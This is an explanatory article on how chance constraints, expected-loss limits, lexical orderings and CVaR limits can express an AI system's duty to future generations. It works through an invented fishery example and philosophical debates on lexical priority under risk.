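# Chance constraints and tail-risk measures in AI objectives that protect future people

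## What does it mean to limit a risk of harm instead of forbidding the harm?

A chance constraint requires the probability of an unwanted event to stay at or below a stated limit. A tail-risk measure quantifies how bad the worst outcomes are, for example as the average loss over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. Control theorists have long studied chance constraints, and financial risk managers rely on tail-risk measures. AI researchers now use both to limit how much risk a system may accept while it pursues another goal.

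When an AI system manages a fishery, a forest or a water supply over many decades, almost everything it does affects people who do not yet exist, and almost none of it is certain to be harmless to them. If its designers forbid every possible harm, they may leave it with no permissible action. Limiting the risk of harm lets the system act, but someone then has to decide how large a risk is acceptable and how to measure it.

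### An objective with a condition

Designers often state what an AI system is for as an optimisation problem: maximise expected benefit, subject to a condition. The system needs a policy, which is a rule that tells it what to do in each situation it may meet. An outcome is one complete course that events may take once the system follows a policy. Since nobody knows in advance which outcome will occur, the designers also need a probability model, which gives each outcome a probability under each policy. The expected benefit of a policy is then the average benefit over all outcomes, with the likelier outcomes counting for more. With π for a policy and B for the benefit, the problem reads

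$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[B] \quad \text{subject to a condition on } \pi .$$

The condition removes some policies, and the system takes the best of those that remain. This setup is used for agents built on language models as well as for robots and factory controllers. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, list hard and soft constraints alongside goals among the basic parts of a language-model agent. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven common ways to write the condition in safe reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error under safety requirements. They remark that researchers have steadily produced algorithms but rarely asked how the formulations relate to one another.

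A condition on probabilities is only as reliable as the model that estimates them. A system that plans ahead may use a learned model to predict the results of each action. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable.

### A fishery that has to last

Suppose that an AI system sets the yearly catch limits of a coastal fishery for the next two centuries. Fishing more now provides more food and income now but leaves fewer fish to breed. Gajardo, Hermosilla and Picarelli (2021), in *On the set of robust sustainable thresholds for uncertain control systems*, describe fishery management as keeping the spawning stock above a critical threshold and the catch above a minimum threshold over time. The AI system in our example has a similar duty, but to people. It must keep every later generation above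 a decent minimum, which means leaving each of them enough fish for the basic needs that the fishery serves.

Let B be the benefit to people alive now. Let V be the violation, the event that at least one later generation falls below the minimum. Let L be the loss, the shortfall of the worst-off later generation as a percentage of the minimum. L is 0 if no later generation falls short and 100 if one gets nothing. Choosing the minimum involves value judgements as well as biological data. *Viability Analysis of Management Frameworks for Fisheries* makes this point about its own thresholds, a minimum stock and a minimum harvest.

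Theories of intergenerational justice offer reasons to put such a minimum before present benefit instead of just adding it to the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intergenerational Justice* defends a sufficiency view, on which all people, whenever they live, have a priority claim to enough. The argument is that a person without food suffers organ damage or dies, whatever their nationality or religion, and people who already have enough cannot make an equally weighty claim to more comfort. People alive now can also ruin the options of remote generations, who cannot affect them in return. The political philosopher John Rawls asked which rule of saving people would choose if they did not know which generation they belonged to and had to want all earlier generations to have followed the same rule. He concluded that people must save until just institutions are secure, but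 need not make their descendants ever richer. Philosophers disagree about how strong the priority should be. Strong sufficientarianism gives absolute priority to people below the threshold, while weak sufficientarianism gives them priority that other claims can sometimes outweigh. The entry finds the weak version more plausible between generations. Richard Arneson and other critics reject priority thresholds altogether because they think any choice of threshold looks arbitrary.

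People alive now can usually know only how likely the consequences of a long-term policy are. In *Ecological-economic viability as a criterion of strong sustainability under uncertainty*, Baumgärtner and Quaas (2007) argue that nobody can guarantee the preservation of natural and economic stocks in an uncertain world. They therefore define a project as sustainable if it keeps those stocks and their services above set thresholds with sufficiently high probability. There are at least four other ways to turn the duty into a formula.

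### The same duty in five formulas

The strict constraint is

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(V)=0 .$$

Forbidding the harm allows only policies under which the modeled probability of any generation falling below the minimum is zero. Gajardo and colleagues use a version without probabilities, which requires the thresholds to hold in every one of a set of possible scenarios. Wachi and colleagues note that conditions of this kind usually reduce a system's performance on its other tasks.

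A lexical ordering excludes nothing and ranks everything. It puts policy π above policy π′ when

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(V)<\mathbb{P}_{\pi'}(V), \quad\text{or}\quad \mathbb{P}_{\pi}(V)=\mathbb{P}_{\pi'}(V)\ \text{ and }\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[B]>\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[B] .$$

Under a lexicographic objective that puts safety first, any cut in the probability of a violation outweighs any gain in benefit, and benefit only breaks ties. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) start from an axiom they call Safety First: a gamble with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every gamble without one. They show that no single-number reward can represent such preferences. The agent needs two numbers for each policy and compares the second only when the first are equal. In their example, an agent gives up a high reward to reduce its chance of an unsafe event, but pursues the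 reward when both routes are equally safe. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) had already built learning algorithms that maximise one reward and then maximise a second without reducing the first.

The limit on expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[L]\le d .$$

An expected-loss constraint requires that the average shortfall over all outcomes not exceed d. It is among the most popular constraints in reinforcement learning, largely because it is convenient. Expected loss has the same additive structure as expected benefit, so a designer can set a penalty λ on each unit of loss, let the system maximise $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[B]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[L]$, and adjust λ until the limit holds.

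Some language models are trained this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer. Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness to maximise helpfulness while keeping the average harm under a limit. It would be better to require every possible response to stay under the limit, but *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this problem is hard to solve with neural networks, so many researchers limit the average instead. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) object that an average is a single statistic and can miss rare catastrophes. A 1 per cent chance of a loss of 80, for instance, has the same expected loss as a certain loss of 0.8.

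Many expected-loss limits also discount later harms, which matters more when the victims live in the future. The designer multiplies a harm t years away by γ to the power t, with γ a little below 1. If γ is 0.97, a harm a hundred years away has about 5 per cent of the weight of the same harm today. According to the Stanford entry, Sidgwick, Ramsey, Rawls and Parfit all reject giving people's well-being less weight merely because it lies in the future. L, as defined above, has no discount. Engineers sometimes drop the discount for practical reasons. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) leaves it out of its chance-constrained problem because future threats are often as important as current ones.

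The chance constraint is

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(V)\le\varepsilon .$$

A violation may be possible, but its probability may not exceed ε. V is the event that at least one later generation falls short, so this is a joint chance constraint, with one limit for all generations together. Baumgärtner and Quaas instead set a separate probability for each threshold and apply it at each date. With the same numbers, this is less strict, because small chances of failure at many dates can add up. Other probabilistic guarantees can easily be mistaken for chance constraints. For example, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions a successor to Safe RLHF that guarantees, with high confidence, that the trained model's average harm is under the limit. That guarantee does not limit how often a seriously harmful answer occurs.

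The last formula limits the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(L)\le c, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(L)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{0}^{\alpha}\mathrm{VaR}_{u}(L)\,du .$$

A limit on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) requires that the average loss over the worst share α of outcomes not exceed c. This average equals the mean of the value-at-risk (VaR) over levels u from 0 to α, where the VaR at level u is the smallest threshold that the loss exceeds with probability at most u. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the example of a warehouse, where a CVaR limit on the penalties for running out of stock controls the damage from rare surges in demand, which a low average penalty would not do. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) likewise presents CVaR as a replacement for expected cost where extreme events matter.

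From here on, ε is the permitted probability of a violation, α is the share of worst outcomes, and a larger loss is worse. Notation differs between papers. Wachi and colleagues write ξ for the limit in most of their formulas, and *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* uses α for the confidence level in its CVaR problem, so its α of 95 per cent corresponds to 5 per cent here. A chance constraint with ε = 0 is the strict constraint, and CVaR with α = 1 is the expected loss. If L is 1 when a violation happens and 0 otherwise, the expected loss is the probability of a violation.

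### Four policies and five verdicts

Suppose the fishery system can choose from four policies, with the invented numbers below. The designers have set the expected-loss limit d at 1, the permitted probability ε at 2 per cent, the share α at 5 per cent and the CVaR limit c at 10.

| Policy | Loss (shortfall of the worst-off later generation) | Expected benefit now | Probability of violation | Expected loss | CVaR, worst 5% |
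|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal catch | 100 with probability 0.2%, otherwise 0 | 10 | 0.2% | 0.2 | 4 |
| Rare collapse | 80 with probability 1%, otherwise 0 | 40 | 1% | 0.8 | 16 |
| Occasional dip | 10 with probability 4%, otherwise 0 | 50 | 4% | 0.4 | 8 |
| Steady drain | 2 for certain | 60 | 100% | 2 | 2 |

The CVaR column gives the average loss over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. Under "occasional dip", those outcomes consist of 4 percentage points with a loss of 10 and 1 point with no loss, which averages to 8. Under "rare collapse", they consist of 1 point with a loss of 80 and 4 points with no loss, which averages to 16.

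The strict constraint rejects all four policies. The lexical ordering selects "minimal catch" because it has the lowest probability of violation, and would do so even if that policy brought no benefit. The expected-loss limit rules out only "steady drain", leaving "occasional dip" as the most beneficial policy. The chance constraint permits only "minimal catch" and "rare collapse", and "rare collapse" brings more benefit. The CVaR limit rules out only "rare collapse", so the system chooses "steady drain". "Rare collapse" is thus the best permissible policy under the chance constraint, permissible but not best under the expected-loss limit, and forbidden under the strict constraint and the CVaR limit.

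Changing the limits would change some verdicts, but some of the disagreement would remain. With α at 5 per cent, every CVaR limit that allows "minimal catch" also allows "steady drain", because the CVaR of "steady drain" is 2 and that of "minimal catch" is 4. This happens because L is small for a generation at 98 per cent of the decent minimum, whereas V counts that generation as a violation like any other. Somebody who thinks that the minimum marks a real moral boundary will find "steady drain" the worst policy in the table, and would have to add a jump to L at the minimum before trusting a CVaR limit or an expected-loss limit to protect that boundary.

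The chance constraint and the lexical ordering also differ in how much present benefit they allow to be given up for safety. Moving from "rare collapse" to "minimal catch" lowers the probability of a violation from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The lexical ordering justifies any sacrifice of present benefit for that reduction, while the chance constraint justifies none, because both policies are already within the limit. A weak sufficientarian presumably wants something in between, which none of the five formulas provides as written. Putting a fixed weight λ on expected loss comes closer, since every further reduction in loss then has some value, but it also lets a large enough benefit to people alive now justify any loss to later generations.

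## Why do strict constraints break down when outcomes are uncertain?

The strict constraint rejected all four fishery policies, including one with a violation probability of only 0.2 per cent. Any other realistic policy would also fail, because no real plan for two centuries of fishing has a violation probability of exactly zero. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that the same problem affects every duty that outranks any amount of some other good, whether the duty comes from Kant, a theory of rights or a ranking of pleasures. He builds on Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's 2006 argument against absolute moral prohibitions.

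### Three ways to treat a risk

The argument has four steps.

1. Some duty has lexical priority. If an agent knows for certain that an act would violate it, no amount of benefit can justify the act.
2. Agents almost never have such certainty. Nearly every act has some probability p of violating the duty, where p is above 0 and below 1.
3. The duty therefore needs a rule for uncertain cases. It can forbid an act whenever p is above 0, or only when p equals 1, or whenever p exceeds some threshold t in between.
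4. Each of these rules has consequences that are very hard to accept.

It is hard to think of a fourth rule for step 3 when only p varies, so the argument depends mostly on step 4.

A constraint that allows no chance of violation rules out every action when every action carries some risk. Anything a person does today might break a promise she has forgotten. If promises bind absolutely and any chance of breaking one is too much, everything she could do is wrong. The fishery system could not satisfy such a constraint even by closing the fishery, because the coastal towns might then lose their boats and skills, and some later generation might go hungry as a result.

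Some philosophers would make zero tolerance workable by absolutely forbidding only intended harm and allowing people to weigh harm that they merely foresee as a side effect. People can perhaps be surer of their own intentions than of the consequences of their acts. Huemer replies that this doesn't remove the uncertainty. If the duty protects only the innocent, a soldier who intends to kill somebody still has to consider how likely that person is to be innocent. The narrower duty also fails future generations, because hardly anybody intends to harm them. Overfishing, for example, hurts them as a side effect, so a ban on intended harm would give them almost no protection.

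The second rule applies the duty only when a violation is certain, so the duty has no practical effect. Under this rule, a large enough benefit to people alive now could justify a policy with a 99.9 per cent probability of ruining a later generation, because the ruin is not certain.

The third rule is in effect a chance constraint, with t as the permitted probability ε. It avoids both extremes, and most of the later debate has been about whether it can work.

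### Why an infinite penalty does not help

A designer might hope to avoid all three rules by keeping a single score and giving every violation an infinite penalty. No amount of benefit could then make up for a certain violation, and the system could go on maximising expected value as usual. The philosopher Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, explains why this fails with the case of a doctor who has three medicines for a fatal disease. All three cure it, but they cause a fatal reaction with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The doctor should obviously give the third. But for every p above 0,

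$$p\times(-\infty)=-\infty ,$$

so each medicine has an expected value of minus infinity, and so does giving no medicine at all. A rule that selects whatever has the highest expected value finds a four-way tie and permits everything. The designer added the penalty to make the system careful, and the result is a system that is indifferent between a one-in-five chance of killing the patient and a chance of one in 100 million. It cannot tell one death from two deaths either.

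In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2017) defends lexical duties against this kind of criticism using better tools from decision theory. He breaks the tie by giving each outcome several scores instead of one. In Smith's version, a death scores (−1, 0) and a headache scores (0, −1). The agent averages each column separately and then applies the lexical ordering from the fishery example, putting deaths first. The three medicines now score −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001 in the first column, and giving nothing scores −1, so the doctor must give the third. A person can therefore accept lexical priority without assigning anything infinite value.

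It also brings back zero tolerance. Suppose a friend has a headache, and a short drive to buy painkillers has a one-in-100-million chance of killing somebody. The drive scores (−0.00000001, 0) and staying at home scores (0, −1). The agent must stay at home, even if the same drive would relieve the headaches of a million friends.

Lee-Stronach gives a public policy case of this kind in his doctoral thesis, *Morality Under Risk* (2018). An official is deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars, which would please passengers. Raising it has a 0.1 per cent chance of a safety loss of 1,000, while keeping the old limit has a 45 per cent chance of a safety loss of 2. The expected losses are 1 and 0.9, so the official must keep the old limit however much passengers would enjoy the new one. This case seems less damaging than the headache case, because an official could reasonably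 worry about an unlikely loss five hundred times as large as the likely one.

### Two permissible acts and an impermissible pair

If zero tolerance is too strict, a threshold looks like the natural repair. Suppose that the fishery system may take any decision with a violation probability of at most 1 per cent. It is considering whether to reopen two bays that feed different towns. Reopening either bay has a 0.9 per cent probability of pushing a later generation in that town below the minimum, the two risks are independent, and each bay would bring large benefits. Each decision is within the limit. The probability that at least one of them leads to a violation is

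$$1-(1-0.009)^2\approx 0.018 ,$$

or about 1.8 per cent. The system may open the first bay and may open the second, but if it treats the two openings as one decision, it may not make it.

Huemer says that such a threshold conflicts with a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is appropriate to do A whether or not one does B, and appropriate to do B whether or not one does A, then it is appropriate to do both. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases where the two acts interact. For example, if cutting either the red or the blue wire would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off, cutting the red wire is appropriate only if the blue one stays intact. The bays do not interact in this way, because each adds the same benefit and the same risk whatever happens to the other.

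Tarsney retells Jackson and Smith's own case in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are about to set off separate avalanches, each of which will kill ten people, and the only way to save either group is to shoot the skier above it. An absolute duty forbids killing people who threaten others innocently but allows killing deliberate attackers. Each skier's probability of being innocent is just below the threshold t. Shooting either one is therefore permissible, but shooting both is not, because the probability that at least one is innocent is above t.

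Duties to bring something about create the reverse problem. Suppose the fishery system must pay for any measure with more than a 1 per cent chance of preventing a famine, whatever the cost. It could reasonably reject two measures with a 0.9 per cent chance each as too expensive. But if they were combined into one programme, the system would have to fund them, because their combined chance would exceed 1 per cent. Huemer makes the same point with the example of a donor who must decide whether to support two struggling artists or the poor.

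Changing the measure of risk does not solve the problem. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves that no fixed threshold on the riskiness of an act can meet all four of these conditions: giving a verdict on every act, permitting some risks, forbidding some acts that are not certain to violate the duty, and judging the same conduct alike whether it is described as one act or several. His result covers thresholds on probability, expected value, variance and other statistical features. For example, two acts with an expected loss of 0.9 each would satisfy a limit of 1 separately but break it together. CVaR limits on single acts presumably have the same problem.

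He also proves that a fixed threshold is a poor guide when every option exceeds it. With ε at 1 per cent, policies with violation probabilities of 3 per cent and 90 per cent are both impermissible. The threshold doesn't help an agent who must choose between them, although the first is plainly less bad.

### Could an agent simply ignore very small risks?

A popular reply is that agents may ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this "discounting" and cites many philosophers who use it to make absolute duties workable under risk, including Lee-Stronach and Tarsney. In Smith's version, the agent deletes every outcome whose probability is below a threshold, rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1 again, and then applies the lexical ordering. The drive to the pharmacy becomes permissible because the fatal accident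 is deleted and only the headache remains.

The result depends on how finely the agent divides the outcomes. Suppose the agent may ignore anything less likely than 1 in 5 million, and a friend asks for a painkiller from a pile of 10 million identical pills, ten of which are poisoned. If "the friend takes a poisoned pill" is one outcome, its probability is 1 in a million, so the agent must consider it. If each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and the agent may ignore all ten. If the agent also treats each harmless pill as a separate outcome, every outcome falls below the threshold and the agent has none left to average.

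The fishery system could make the same mistake by assessing each year separately. A 1 per cent chance of collapse, spread evenly over the next two centuries, is a 0.005 per cent chance in any given year. If the system ignored every chance below 0.01 per cent, it would ignore the risk of collapse altogether.

Lee-Stronach foresaw this and proposed ignoring an outcome only if it is much less likely than the most probable one, so that at least one outcome always remains. But Smith shows that dividing outcomes more finely can still change which ones count, and therefore the verdict, and that these changes may continue indefinitely.

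Smith concludes that probability is the wrong measure for deciding what to ignore, and suggests abnormality instead. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would call for a special explanation. If a sober driver in a sound car has a fatal accident on a short trip, something must explain it, such as a failed brake or a sudden faint. If somebody spends an hour in a quarantine ward without protection and catches the disease, nothing special has to explain it, even if the infection happened in one particular second that was very unlikely in advance. Probabilities of separate outcomes add up, but abnormality follows a different rule:

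$$\mathrm{ab}(X\text{ or }Y)=\min\{\mathrm{ab}(X),\,\mathrm{ab}(Y)\} .$$

When an agent splits an outcome into parts, at least one part is as normal as the whole, so the agent cannot eliminate a normal outcome by dividing it finely. Smith proves that beyond some point further division no longer changes any verdict.

The formula also answers the two-acts objection. If a violation by each of two acts would be too abnormal to count, so would a violation by at least one of them. But the same holds for any number of acts. A billion drives that each carry a one-in-100-million risk of a death will cause about ten deaths on average, and at least one death is practically certain. Yet as long as each accident would be abnormal, the formula classes "at least one accident" as equally abnormal, and the agent may ignore it. Smith admits that a probable outcome can count as negligible on his account and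 finds this troubling. He suggests a more demanding threshold when the stakes are high, and adds that his rule permits agents to ignore such outcomes but does not require it.

His measure is also very strict about pure chance. Even if only one pill in a billion is poisoned, picking it at random needs no special explanation, so the risk always counts and the lexical duty forbids the painkiller. A run of poor breeding years in a fishery might well be ordinary bad luck of this kind. According to *Three conceptions of risk*, even Ebert and colleagues, who have defended the abnormality account, accept that it cannot provide everything people need from a notion of risk.

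### Where could a threshold come from?

Critics also complain that thresholds are arbitrary. If a 0.27 probability of breaking a promise is fine, why should 0.28 be strictly forbidden? Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from a principle that almost everybody accepts, which is that we should not choose stochastically dominated options. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one. Choosing a dominated option seems irrational whatever one thinks about risk.

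In his example, somebody has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. If there was a promise, keeping it is worth +∞ and breaking it −∞. If there was none, painting is worth 5 and the game 20. When the promise has a probability of exactly one half, the chances of reaching each level are these:

| Option | At least −∞ | At least 5 | At least 20 | +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
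| Painting | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Game | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Painting is always at least as likely as the game to reach a given value, and sometimes more likely, so it dominates. If the probability of a promise falls to 49 per cent, the game has a 51 per cent chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has only a 49 per cent chance, so painting no longer dominates. The threshold for dominance is therefore one half. It drops to 0.4 if the team also has a one-in-three chance of losing and a lost game is worth −10. The infinite values cause no problem here because the comparison doesn't multiply them by probabilities.

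A threshold of one half is much too lax for protecting future people. Tarsney finds it implausible that a judge need not worry about a 49 per cent chance of punishing an innocent person, and he presents his result as the least caution that an absolute duty requires. The derivation also assumes both that keeping the promise is infinitely good and that breaking it is infinitely bad. Without the first assumption, painting never dominates, because the game always has some chance of reaching 20 and painting has none. A duty not to harm later generations does not obviously make every harmless act infinitely good. Tarsney reports that when agents are also uncertain about the background value of their options, either assumption alone can be enough, and the threshold can fall as close to zero as one likes. How far it falls then depends on how uncertain the agent is, which is an odd basis for the safety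 of later generations.

A threshold can also come from a limit on the value of lesser goods. Lee-Stronach discusses a rule on which benefits that compete with a duty count for less and less as they accumulate, so that their total value never exceeds some bound. Suppose the benefits of fishing can never be worth more than 1 in total, and a violation has a disvalue of 100. Then no amount of fishing can justify a violation probability above 1 per cent, because the expected disvalue would be greater than 1. Below that probability, a large enough benefit can justify the risk.

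This version gives consistent advice about the two bays. The first bay might bring a benefit of 0.95 at an expected cost of 0.9, so it would be worth opening. The second could then add at most 0.05 in benefit, against another 0.9 in cost, so the system would leave it closed. Opening one bay affects whether the other is worth opening, so the two decisions are no longer independent in the way Huemer's principle requires. The drawback is that the second town's food counts for almost nothing because the first town has already eaten. Lee-Stronach concedes that such a rule needs a justification, and looks for one in the idea that the value of doing good depends on not doing wrong in the process. That may explain why benefits lose value when they come from wrongdoing, but it does less to explain why one town's benefit should reduce the value of another's.

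### Applying the limit to a whole policy

The remaining way to deal with the two bays is to judge them together. Huemer considers a reply, close to one he attributes to Patrick Hawley, in which the threshold applies to sequences of acts. The system may open either bay, but opening both would exceed the threshold. Whether it may open one bay now depends on whether it has opened the other, so the paradox disappears.

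Tarsney argues instead that absolute duties apply to each choice separately. On his view, a person may shoot both skiers if she may shoot each, even with a single bullet, because one movement of the finger can carry out two choices. He accepts the unwelcome consequence that shooting becomes impermissible if the only options are to shoot both skiers with one bullet or to spare both, because there is then just one choice and its risk is above the threshold.

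Tarsney tests the options with a chain of cases, each of which seems permissible if the one before it is. It seems permissible to run a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten. If so, a thousand people may each do this independently, although at least one innocent death is then about 99.996 per cent likely. One person may then do it a thousand times in her life, or all at once by pressing a thousand buttons, or by pressing a master button that does what all the others do, or by pressing the master button when there are no others. The last case differs little from knowingly killing ten people to save ten thousand, which an absolute duty forbids. Somebody who applies the limit to a whole life will reject the case where one person takes the risk a thousand times. Tarsney objects that a person could then lose permission to take a risk only because she had used up her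 "moral risk budget". He thinks the least implausible place to stop is the case where the master button is the only button.

When designers choose a policy for an AI system, they settle thousands of later acts in one decision, which looks a lot like pressing the only button. If so, even on Tarsney's view the limit on what designers may choose should apply to the policy as a whole.

Applying the limit to whole policies has drawbacks, however. Huemer gives the example of criminal courts. Suppose that t is 1 per cent and that courts convict only when the probability of innocence is 1 in 100,000, a thousandth of that limit. A million convictions would still punish about ten innocent people on average, and the probability of punishing at least one would be above 99.99 per cent. The limit would therefore forbid the whole criminal justice system, even though each defendant would be extremely well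 protected. Similarly, a long-lived AI system would have to keep the average risk of each year's decisions at about 0.005 per cent to keep its total risk over two hundred years at 1 per cent. Its designers may find that no useful policy meets this limit, and would then have to accept a higher total risk.

A limit on total risk must also specify whose acts count. If it includes the acts of others, a jury today needs stronger evidence because other juries convicted people yesterday. If it includes only the agent's own acts, the standard of proof depends on the jurors' past convictions. With a limit of 5 per cent, a new jury could convict at 95 per cent certainty, while a jury that had already convicted somebody with a 4 per cent chance of innocence would need 99 per cent. Counting only an agent's own acts would also allow a second AI system to double the total risk along a coast while each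 system stayed within its own limit.

A limit on the risk to each person, rather than on the total risk, would permit criminal courts, since any one defendant has only a small chance of being wrongly punished. Huemer shows that such a limit gives very bad results in other cases. If the limit is 10 per cent, a soldier who can end a war may not shoot one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being innocent. But he may let a computer destroy one of ten cities picked at random, which is certain to kill a million innocent people, because each inhabitant's risk is only 10 per cent. Similarly, a policy certain to ruin one of the next hundred generations, chosen at random, would satisfy a 1 per cent limit for each generation. For a duty to all later generations, that seems much worse than an overly strict limit on the total risk.

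### Lexical utility and the precautionary principle

Some philosophers accept lexical priority under risk. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches, for example, propose using lexical utilities to model the precautionary principle, which is roughly the idea that a serious threat can justify protective measures before scientists are certain about it. The first score is −1 if a catastrophe occurs and 0 if it does not, so its average is minus the probability of catastrophe. The second score covers everything else. This is the same lexical ordering as before, with catastrophe as the violation.

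The model explains why precaution does not require certainty, and because it compares options, it can still recommend one when all of them are dangerous. But critics object to the absolute priority it gives to reducing the risk of catastrophe. Lee-Stronach concedes that under lexicographic rules in general, the slightest prospect of doing right outweighs any certainty of doing good. In the fishery, the rule would select "minimal catch" even if that policy lowered the probability of collapse by only one part in a billion. No fishery model is that accurate, so an error in the model could determine whether people are fed.

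Measuring the risk of catastrophe over the long run makes the rule a little less extreme. A society that spends everything on a tiny reduction in risk this year may have nothing left for a larger reduction later, so the rule itself requires some restraint. But other benefits still count only if they help reduce risk further. People could go hungry for centuries, and their hunger would matter in its own right only if two policies had exactly equal risks.

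A threshold repairs this if it decides which differences in probability matter. The agent can first minimise the excess over the permitted probability,

$$\max\{\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(V)-\varepsilon,\ 0\} ,$$

and then maximise expected benefit among the policies that tie. With ε at 2 per cent, the system again chooses "rare collapse", as it did under the chance constraint. If only "occasional dip" and "steady drain" were available, no policy would satisfy the chance constraint, but the system would still choose "occasional dip" because its excess is 2 percentage points and not 98. The agent can then act on ordinary days and still prefer the smaller danger on terrible ones.

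Huemer would rather give up lexical priority. If a violation that is sure to happen has a large but finite weight W, one with probability p has weight p × W, which avoids both the infinite penalty and the two-acts objection. Huemer thinks that justice and rights can remain very important on this view, so that only extreme circumstances outweigh them. But W works like the fixed penalty λ, so a large enough benefit to people alive now can still outweigh any harm to future people. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to use a probability threshold somewhere between zero, which would forbid everything, and certainty, which would forbid nothing.

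Designers who use a chance constraint also have to specify whether its threshold applies to each year or to the whole period. If a fishery system has an independent 0.9 per cent risk of a violation each year, it stays within a yearly limit of 1 per cent for two hundred years, but the probability of at least one violation over that period is about 84 per cent.

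## How does a chance constraint work, and how does an agent plan under one?

The mathematicians Abraham Charnes and William Cooper developed chance constraints in the 1950s while helping Standard Oil of New Jersey schedule the production, storage and distribution of heating oil. Demand depended on the weather, and company policy was to meet all demand. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recall in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* that the team first modelled the weather as an opponent in a game and planned for its worst move. This model didn't suit the problem because weather isn't an adversary. The team also found that some winters would create more demand than the company could meet. This had already happened several times, and each time had required emergency measures outside the company's control.

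The team therefore rewrote the policy as a rule that must hold almost always. *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958) covered the oil schedule, and *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) presented the general method.

The method was meant for planning over time from the beginning. It produces a decision rule, or policy, and much depends on what information the rule may use. If a fishery fixed its catches for the next two centuries today, its rule would ignore everything it later observed. A realistic rule responds to what has happened so far. A clairvoyant rule would use knowledge of every future breeding season. Nobody could follow it, but comparing it with a realistic rule shows the value of better information.

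### One limit or several

Suppose that eight generations live during the fishery's two centuries, and let V_i be the event that generation i falls below the decent minimum. A single chance constraint covers one of these events, while the joint constraint used so far covers them all:

$$\mathbb{P}(V_i)\le\varepsilon_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{P}(V_1\text{ or }V_2\text{ or }\dots\text{ or }V_8)\le\varepsilon .$$

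With separate limits of 2 per cent and independent risks, the joint risk can reach about 15 per cent.

*Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), an overview of the field, credits joint constraints to Miller and Wagner. Their paper, *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965), showed that under certain restrictions a planner can rewrite such a problem as one without random quantities. But joint constraints are generally hard to handle. Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, explain that checking one means computing an integral over many uncertain quantities at once. The set of acceptable plans is also usually nonconvex, so a compromise between two plans that satisfy the limit can break it.

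Planners often get around this with Boole's inequality, which says that the probability of at least one event is never greater than the sum of the separate probabilities:

$$\mathbb{P}(V_1\text{ or }\dots\text{ or }V_8)\ \le\ \mathbb{P}(V_1)+\dots+\mathbb{P}(V_8) .$$

If the planner keeps each generation's risk at or below 0.25 per cent, the joint risk cannot exceed 2 per cent. This holds whether or not the risks are independent, so the planner doesn't need to know how they are connected.

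The inequality can be far too cautious when failures occur together. If eight generations each face an independent risk of 0.25 per cent, the joint risk is 1.98 per cent, barely below the inequality's bound of 2 per cent. But if the only threat is a single early collapse that would ruin all eight generations, the joint risk is just 0.25 per cent. The planner has then given up benefits to keep the risk at one-eighth of the limit. Fish stocks that recover slowly are probably closer to this second case.

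A planner can also merge the conditions by tracking only the worst-off generation, as the loss L does in the fishery example. This turns a joint constraint into a single one without approximation. But the overview warns that merging can destroy the structure that made the original conditions easy to work with.

### From a probability to a safety margin

A single chance constraint often amounts to a safety margin. Suppose that a generation needs a spawning stock of at least s, and that the fishery model predicts a stock with mean m and standard deviation σ, the usual measure of how widely outcomes spread around their average. If the stock follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, its probability of falling below s is at most δ exactly when

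$$m\ \ge\ s+z_{\delta}\,\sigma ,$$

where z_δ is the number of standard deviations that leaves a share δ of the bell curve beyond it. For a limit of 1 per cent, z is 2.33. If the generation needs 100,000 tonnes and σ is 10,000 tonnes, the system must aim for an average stock of at least 123,300 tonnes. The randomness has disappeared from the problem, and the planner only has to keep a predicted average above a fixed number. Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, worked out conditions under which such a replacement is possible.

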